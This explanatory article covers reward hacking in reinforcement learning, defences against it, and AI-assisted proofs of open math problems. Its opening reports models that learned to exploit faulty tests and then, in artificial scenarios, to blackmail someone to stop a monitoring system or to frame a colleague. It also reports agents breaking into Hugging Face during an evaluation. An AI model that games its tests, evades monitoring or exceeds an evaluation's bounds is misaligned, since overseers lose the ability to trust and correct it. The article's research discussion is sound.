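Jose and Stastny reproduced the main effect with Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, so honest solutions earned nothing, and described the available exploits in the prompt. The runs that learned to exploit the tests were doing so almost every time by the end of training, after only 24 steps. These runs also scored higher on a combined measure of misalignment, which included scenarios where the model could blackmail someone to stop the introduction of a system that would monitor it, or frame a colleague to gain more influence.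 Runs that never learned to exploit the tests showed no such increase.

A remedy called inoculation prompting worked in both studies. The training prompt states that exploiting the tests is acceptable in this case. The model still learns to exploit them, but the misbehaviour doesn't spread, perhaps because the exploit no longer counts as an example of bad conduct. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same effect in advance by training a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as harmless. The model then spoke well of reward hacking, but once it learned to reward hack, it became more misaligned than a model that hadn't been trained on the documents.

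The prompts don't always work. Golechha and colleagues (2026) saw no measurable benefit from them in another replication. Anthropic reports that it can be hard to choose an effective prompt in advance, and that longer training sometimes weakened the effect. The tests of misbehaviour also use artificial scenarios, so it is uncertain how often such models would do harm in ordinary use. In one real incident, OpenAI agents broke into the platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that the agents seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

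### Defences and their costs

The most direct defence is a grader with fewer errors. When Jose and Stastny removed the exploits from their environment, misalignment didn't rise, but this requires knowing the exploits beforehand. Mahmoud and colleagues replaced their rubric judge, GPT-4o-mini, with GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. The share of newly credited items that the stronger models rejected dropped to 15–21% in medicine and 19–28% in science, and stopped growing. But when those stronger models judged without the rubric, they still preferred the untrained policy to the one trained with GPT-OSS-120B as judge.

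Changing how the items combine can help with that. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups related items and gives credit only if a response satisfies every item in the group. Suppose a policy satisfies the crucial item in a group 10% of the time and two easy ones 90% of the time each. Improving on the crucial item increases the expected credit by 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 of the group's weight per unit of probability, compared with 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for an easy one. With the wording unchanged, grouping raised the score on the physicians' criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. Rewriting the groups and adding conditions that cancel their credit raised it to 36.8, still far below the untrained model's 54.1. Putting every item into a single group gave a similar score, but rewards were identical within about two-thirds of the sampled rollout groups, so those rollouts provided no training signal.

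*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training starts. It also describes a method that randomly leaves out some items at every step, so the policy never trains on the same rubric twice.

Refreshing a reward model means collecting new judgements on the policy's latest responses, including its exploits. In PRIME, a frozen scorer got worse and an updated one improved, which suggests that refreshing can work well. Aouad and colleagues' pessimistic bound doesn't rule this out, because the bound assumes that nobody uses information about quality to choose which responses to compare. Refreshing requires a continuing supply of reliable labels. In PRIME, they came from an answer key, but for essays or medical advice they have to come from people or a better judge. Using several reward models together takes fewer resources and reduces over-optimization without eliminating it, according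 to work cited in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Limiting how far the policy can drift from the base model keeps it from finding the worst exploits, but also limits real improvement. Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training early. At any given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty. In the medical experiments, a strong enough penalty restored the score on the physicians' criteria by keeping the policy close to the untrained model on every measure. Aouad and colleagues suggest letting the permitted KL divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so ten times as much data would allow an increase of about 2.3.

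A held-out grader, whose scores never enter the reward, can show when to stop training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical run with the weak judge, the score on an independent health benchmark peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. The panel of three strong models did detect the problem, but it requires three expensive judgements for every rubric item.

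The researchers also found a signal that requires fewer resources than the panel. They had the policy write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the same policy without the rubric. While this gap was shrinking, the policy was still learning to follow the rubric. The measure closely followed the panel's scores, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and reached its best value within 100 steps of when those scores peaked.

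Held-out graders can be wrong too. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judges who were not shown a rubric compared science answers from before and after training. One preferred the untrained model in about 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. A developer using only one judge would have had no sign that its verdict was in doubt.

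## Unsolved research problems and the scores available for them

Nearly all the training described so far uses solved problems, for which a trainer can supply an answer key, a hint or part of a solution. Open problems have none of these, so progress on them depends on what a grader can measure in an attempt without knowing the answer, which varies widely between problems.

### When quality is a number

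Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives the example of finding the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A program can check that the 11 hexagons fit without overlapping and then measure the outer one. Success means beating the record, but the measurement also tracks progress, because arrangements that fall short of the record can still be ranked by size.

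Google DeepMind built AlphaEvolve for problems like this. It works in a loop:

1. Google's Gemini model reads a description of the problem together with some earlier programs.
2. It writes a new Python program, which may be hundreds of lines long, to construct a solution.
3. A grader runs the program and scores the result.
4. AlphaEvolve stores the program and uses the scores to choose which stored programs to put in the next prompts.

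AlphaEvolve evolves programs without updating Gemini's parameters, so a successful program can influence later attempts only by appearing in their prompts.

In 2025, the mathematicians Terence Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano and two colleagues at DeepMind tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, matched it on 36 and fell short on the other eight. Gómez-Serrano said an expert might have obtained any one of the results in a few months, while the team needed a day or two for each.

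A search can also turn up something that its score doesn't measure. Another group asked AlphaEvolve for pairs of permutations (orderings of a set of items) with a large value of a quantity called the d-invariant. AlphaEvolve wrote a program of about 50 lines, which shrank to about five when the number of items was a power of 2. The mathematicians studied the short version and found that the permutations between each pair formed a high-dimensional cube, a structure nobody had noticed in 50 years.

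### Training on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) introduces TTT-Discover, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on a single open problem while the model is working on it. The model is OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. Each run has 50 updates with 512 rollouts per update and costs about $500.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average reward, but a discovery needs only one excellent attempt. TTT-Discover therefore trains the model to increase

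log(average of e^(βR))

where R is the reward and β controls how much the best attempts count. Suppose a safe approach always earns 1, while a risky one earns 1.5 in one attempt out of ten and 0 otherwise. Dividing the objective by β puts it on the same scale as the reward:

| β | Safe approach | Risky approach |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the ordinary average) | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
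| 5 | 1.00 | 1.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.27 |

With a large enough β, training favours the risky approach, the only one that could break a record of 1.2. But a large β makes early training unstable, and a small one gives late improvements almost no weight, so the software adjusts β during the run.

The other change is that most rollouts start from an earlier solution. The software ranks stored solutions by the best result any attempt has reached from them, and adds a bonus for solutions it has rarely tried.

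The table compares TTT-Discover with the best earlier results and with 25,600 attempts by the untrained model:

| Problem | Better if | Best human | Best earlier AI | Untrained model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.50973 | 1.50314 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.9015 | 0.9610 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
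| Speed of a program for AI chips (microseconds) | Lower | 1,371 | – | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| AtCoder programming contest | Higher | 566,997 | 558,026 | 554,171 | 567,062 |

Erdős's 1955 problem is to split the numbers from 1 to 2n into two equal sets so that no single difference between their members occurs too often. TTT-Discover improved the bound by only 0.000048, but this was 16 times AlphaEvolve's improvement. The untrained model also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem, so training doesn't account for the whole advance. TTT-Discover failed to beat the record on the second autocorrelation inequality and on another programming task for AI chips.

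Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested how much the training contributed by removing parts of the method. These are the best times, in microseconds, for the chip program:

| Training | Every attempt starts from scratch | Attempts start from earlier solutions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5,352 | 2,061 |
| Raise the average reward | 5,329 | 1,986 |
| Favour the best attempts | 5,274 | 1,203 |

Reinforcement learning achieved almost nothing when every attempt started from scratch. Reusing earlier solutions cut the time by more than 60% without any training. Only reuse combined with the new objective beat the best human time of 1,371. The comparison covers a single task, so the smaller differences may be due to chance, but it suggests that much of the improvement came from search and that ordinary reinforcement learning would have added little.

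The score must also measure what people want. A mathematical bound does, because the number is itself the result they are after. TTT-Discover also improved a method for removing noise from measurements of gene activity in single cells, raising its benchmark score from 0.64 to 0.71. Eric Sun, a biologist at MIT who reviewed the result, warned that better scores on such metrics don't always lead to new biological insights.

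### Why one problem can be enough

Wei points out that a model can reasonably be trained on the same problem it is tested on, which he calls "train=test", when solving a single unsolved problem is the whole goal. This is normally a mistake because the model can do well by memorising the answers, which leaves its performance on other problems unknown. But nobody knows the answer to an unsolved problem, so the model can't have memorised it, and a valid solution is valuable even if the model has become useless for everything else.

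When Yang trained a model repeatedly on 60 hard physics problems, it got better at those problems but not at others. That was disappointing for a general-purpose model, but the same result on 60 open problems would have been a major success, even with no improvement elsewhere.

General training can still help, even if it isn't necessary. *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (2026) trained a model on records of evolutionary searches over 371 optimisation tasks, and the model became better at 22 tasks it hadn't trained on. On mathematical tasks, this training also combined well with reinforcement learning on the individual problem. A separate model can also write the solutions. In *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026), a small model trains on the problem and proposes broad changes of approach, and a larger, fixed model turns them into complete programs.

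TTT-Discover works only with continuous rewards. Yuksekgonul and colleagues name pass-or-fail problems as the most important direction for future work, and most famous conjectures are of that kind.

### Proved or not proved

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, states that the zeros of the zeta function that determine how the prime numbers are distributed all lie on a single vertical line. Lean can check a formal proof of this exactly, so the criterion of success is nearly ideal.

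The same check doesn't measure how close a failed proof is to being complete. If an attempt proves 99 of the 100 lemmas it needs, Lean rejects it whether the last one would take an afternoon or is as hard as the original hypothesis. A model rewarded only for complete proofs would learn nothing until it produced one, as on the star graphs.

A related problem does have a graded score, which is the share of the zeros proven to lie on the line. Over several decades, mathematicians had raised this share to at least 41.6%. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised it to 67.2%.

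Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis itself. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked, and Sumner told it to try again. It then spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 copies of itself, which wrote hundreds of Python scripts, ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's work. Sumner's input was mostly encouragement. Claude reached the new bound by combining several earlier lines of research, and it also helped produce a Lean proof of the bound.

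This work would have counted as a failure if the only measure were whether it proved the hypothesis, but the percentage showed that it was a substantial advance. A higher percentage does not necessarily bring a proof closer, though. Even 100% wouldn't prove the hypothesis, because the percentage is a limit over ever more zeros, and infinitely many exceptions could remain if they became rare enough. Anthropic did not expect Claude's techniques to lead to a proof, and Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* described the hypothesis as no closer to being solved.

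### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

Three months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Claude proved it. On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the hypothesis and its generalisation to a family of related functions, the Dirichlet L-functions. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, with no readable paper.

*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises four questions to ask about any such proof, which Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had recently listed. Does the theorem written in Lean mean the same as the original problem? Does Lean compile the code without errors? Does the code prove the theorem it states? Does the proof work only because of a bug in Lean's kernel? The first question was easier than usual to answer because the proof used the definition of the hypothesis already in Lean's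 mathematical library, so nobody had to trust a new translation.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that both Lean's kernel and an independently written one accepted the proof. On 25 November, Luke Sernau, Claude and colleagues at Anthropic released a version more than 200 times shorter, at about 76,000 lines. Six kernels accepted it the next day.

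The proof took much more human guidance than the August bound. In a Quanta Magazine report that Torres cites, Konstantin Kakaes describes an expert guiding Claude through months of repeated work. Alpöge had a simpler setting in which the main ideas already worked, and he steered Claude towards a version of the real problem that resembled that setting.

Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*, traces the argument to Stepanov's method, which proved an analogous statement for curves over finite fields. That method uses polynomials that vanish many times at the same point, and whole numbers have no obvious equivalent. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating the repeated vanishing with a long chain of operations called theta lifts.

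Lean was used to check whether the proof was correct. Alpöge probably provided much of the direction, judging which partial results looked promising before any proof was complete. These accounts do not describe training Claude on the hypothesis. Reinforcement learning may well have contributed to Claude's general mathematical ability, but nobody outside Anthropic can say how much of the proof depended on it.

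### Navier-Stokes

OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, relied far more on large-scale search. One of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smoothly always stays smooth under these equations. OpenAI's system proved that the flow can develop a singularity, where its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

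OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the company had been training a new internal model since 28 August. On 1 September, after hearing a rumour that two of the prize problems had been solved, its researchers set groups of agents to work on all the open ones. The agents could run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Some groups tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to prove the opposite.

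The researchers also included easier problems, such as finding a singularity in the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. Nearly 100 agents solved it in about 50 hours. The researchers took this as a sign that Navier-Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved agents to it from the other prize problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts. Later, they used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to collect the most useful insights from each group and pass them to the others.

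The successful group had about 10,000 agents and found the proof about 88 hours after the effort began. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, took 17 more hours to formalise and check it in Lean. The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens while solving the problem. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that executives put the cost in the millions of dollars.

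Like the easier star graphs, the Euler problem was an intermediate step, and people used its solution to direct the search. In its account, OpenAI doesn't credit the proof to reinforcement learning on the Navier-Stokes problem. The agents did switch to a further trained version of the model during the search, but OpenAI doesn't say what that training involved.

The agents may also have benefited indirectly from other people's work. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, had spent almost a year on related problems, using both Claude and Codex. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI adopted their method, known as forcing, after learning of their progress. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the method earlier. In Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough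 amid swirl of controversy*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck denied that the pair's prompts or proofs had influenced the model's. OpenAI says its agents never saw the pair's work before publication, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products had helped to improve its models. The rumour was also a kind of hint, since it suggested that current AI could solve such problems.

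The criterion for solving the prize problem turned out to be less settled than its wording suggests. OpenAI's proof applies a smooth external force to the fluid, which the official formulation allows. Scientific American reported that many experts imagine the problem without such a force, so some may regard the proof as using a loophole. Torres cites a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that the formal proof and the written one don't correspond, so checking the formal proof in Lean doesn't verify the written one.

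In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster used AI heavily to prove that a singularity can form without an external force. Their strategy, outlined in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026), was to build an approximate solution numerically and then use rigorous perturbation theory to show that an exact solution exists near it. A strategy like this can give part of a pass-or-fail problem a graded score, because a computer can measure how closely the approximate solution satisfies the equations. Finding the strategy is harder to score, and mathematicians already expected that this one might work.

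Some open problems need much less. Torres also cites Kakaes on 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. A model that can already solve a problem in one attempt needs no signal of progress while working on it, though it may have needed one when it was learning mathematics.

### When people disagree about what a good result is

Mathematicians agree on what counts as a proof, but they want more than certainty from one. Tao ranks the November results by how well people have understood them. The Euler proof is readable, the Navier-Stokes proof still needs a proper write-up, and the Riemann proof appeared only in Lean. According to Maier, two days after the Riemann proof's release, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain it from end to end. Before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) had warned that a mainly AI-generated solution to the Navier-Stokes problem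 could spoil the problem as a source of further advances. He considered its direct practical importance limited.

A reward for passing Lean's check doesn't measure any of this, since the versions with 17 million and 76,000 lines would both receive the full reward. A trainer could easily reward shorter proofs, as AlphaProof's training did. But the shortest proof isn't always the one people learn most from, and mathematicians may disagree about which one is.

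Most research doesn't even have a proof to check. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a new diet of only bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a moment but which would take years to test on a general population. A trial could at least measure the diet's effect, but readers of a research report can also disagree about whether its question was worth answering.

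Experts could mark such reports by hand, which would give a graded score even for open-ended research. But they would have to mark every attempt, and TTT-Discover needs 25,600 attempts in a run. Experts might also disagree about which findings matter, so the score would depend on who gave it. Automating the grading wouldn't easily solve this, because a model might prefer its own output to better work by people, and training on such judgements could make the work worse.

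### Whether alignment research can be scored

Alignment research aims to make AI systems act as people intend, including when people can't check what the systems do. If AI could do this research, the research might keep up with the systems it is meant to make safe. The share of this work that AI could learn to do through reinforcement learning depends partly on how much of it can be scored.

Progress on some of these problems can clearly be scored. Researchers can plant a known fault in a model and measure how often a method detects it. Anwar and colleagues measured how many hidden exploits a monitor caught before and after they applied their training method. A system like AlphaEvolve could try thousands of variations on such a method and keep the ones that catch the most exploits at a fixed rate of false alarms. Jose and Stastny's combined measure of misalignment could score ways of stopping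 reward hacking from spreading to other behaviour. In these experiments, researchers know the right answers because they designed the setup, and partial success scores higher than none.

The case for automating research can extend beyond experiments. People can often recognise a good argument that they couldn't have found themselves, so experts could grade AI-written research and train a judge model on their grades, as DeepSeek did for proofs.

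The mathematicians who graded DeepSeek's proofs largely shared a standard, but researchers disagree about basic questions in alignment, such as what it would mean for a system to have good values, whose intentions should count, and what evidence would justify trusting a system more capable than its overseers. A judge trained on one group's answers would reproduce that group's views. Averaging several groups' answers would give a number without settling who was right.

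Existing scores measure how a system behaves in tests, but researchers mainly need to know how it will behave when failure would matter and nobody can check. A method could score well because it makes a model safer or because it teaches the model to recognise the tests. The true outcome might become visible only after people had relied on the system, too late to use as a reward. Planted faults may also differ from natural ones, and the harder researchers search for a high score, the more likely they are to select a method that exploits the difference.

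How far automation can go therefore depends on whether progress on the measurable parts carries over to the rest. It may carry over where the measured ability is useful in itself, such as detecting exploits. It may not for the central questions. The proven share of zeta zeros on the critical line rose by more than half without bringing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis any closer, even though mathematicians knew exactly what they still had to show.
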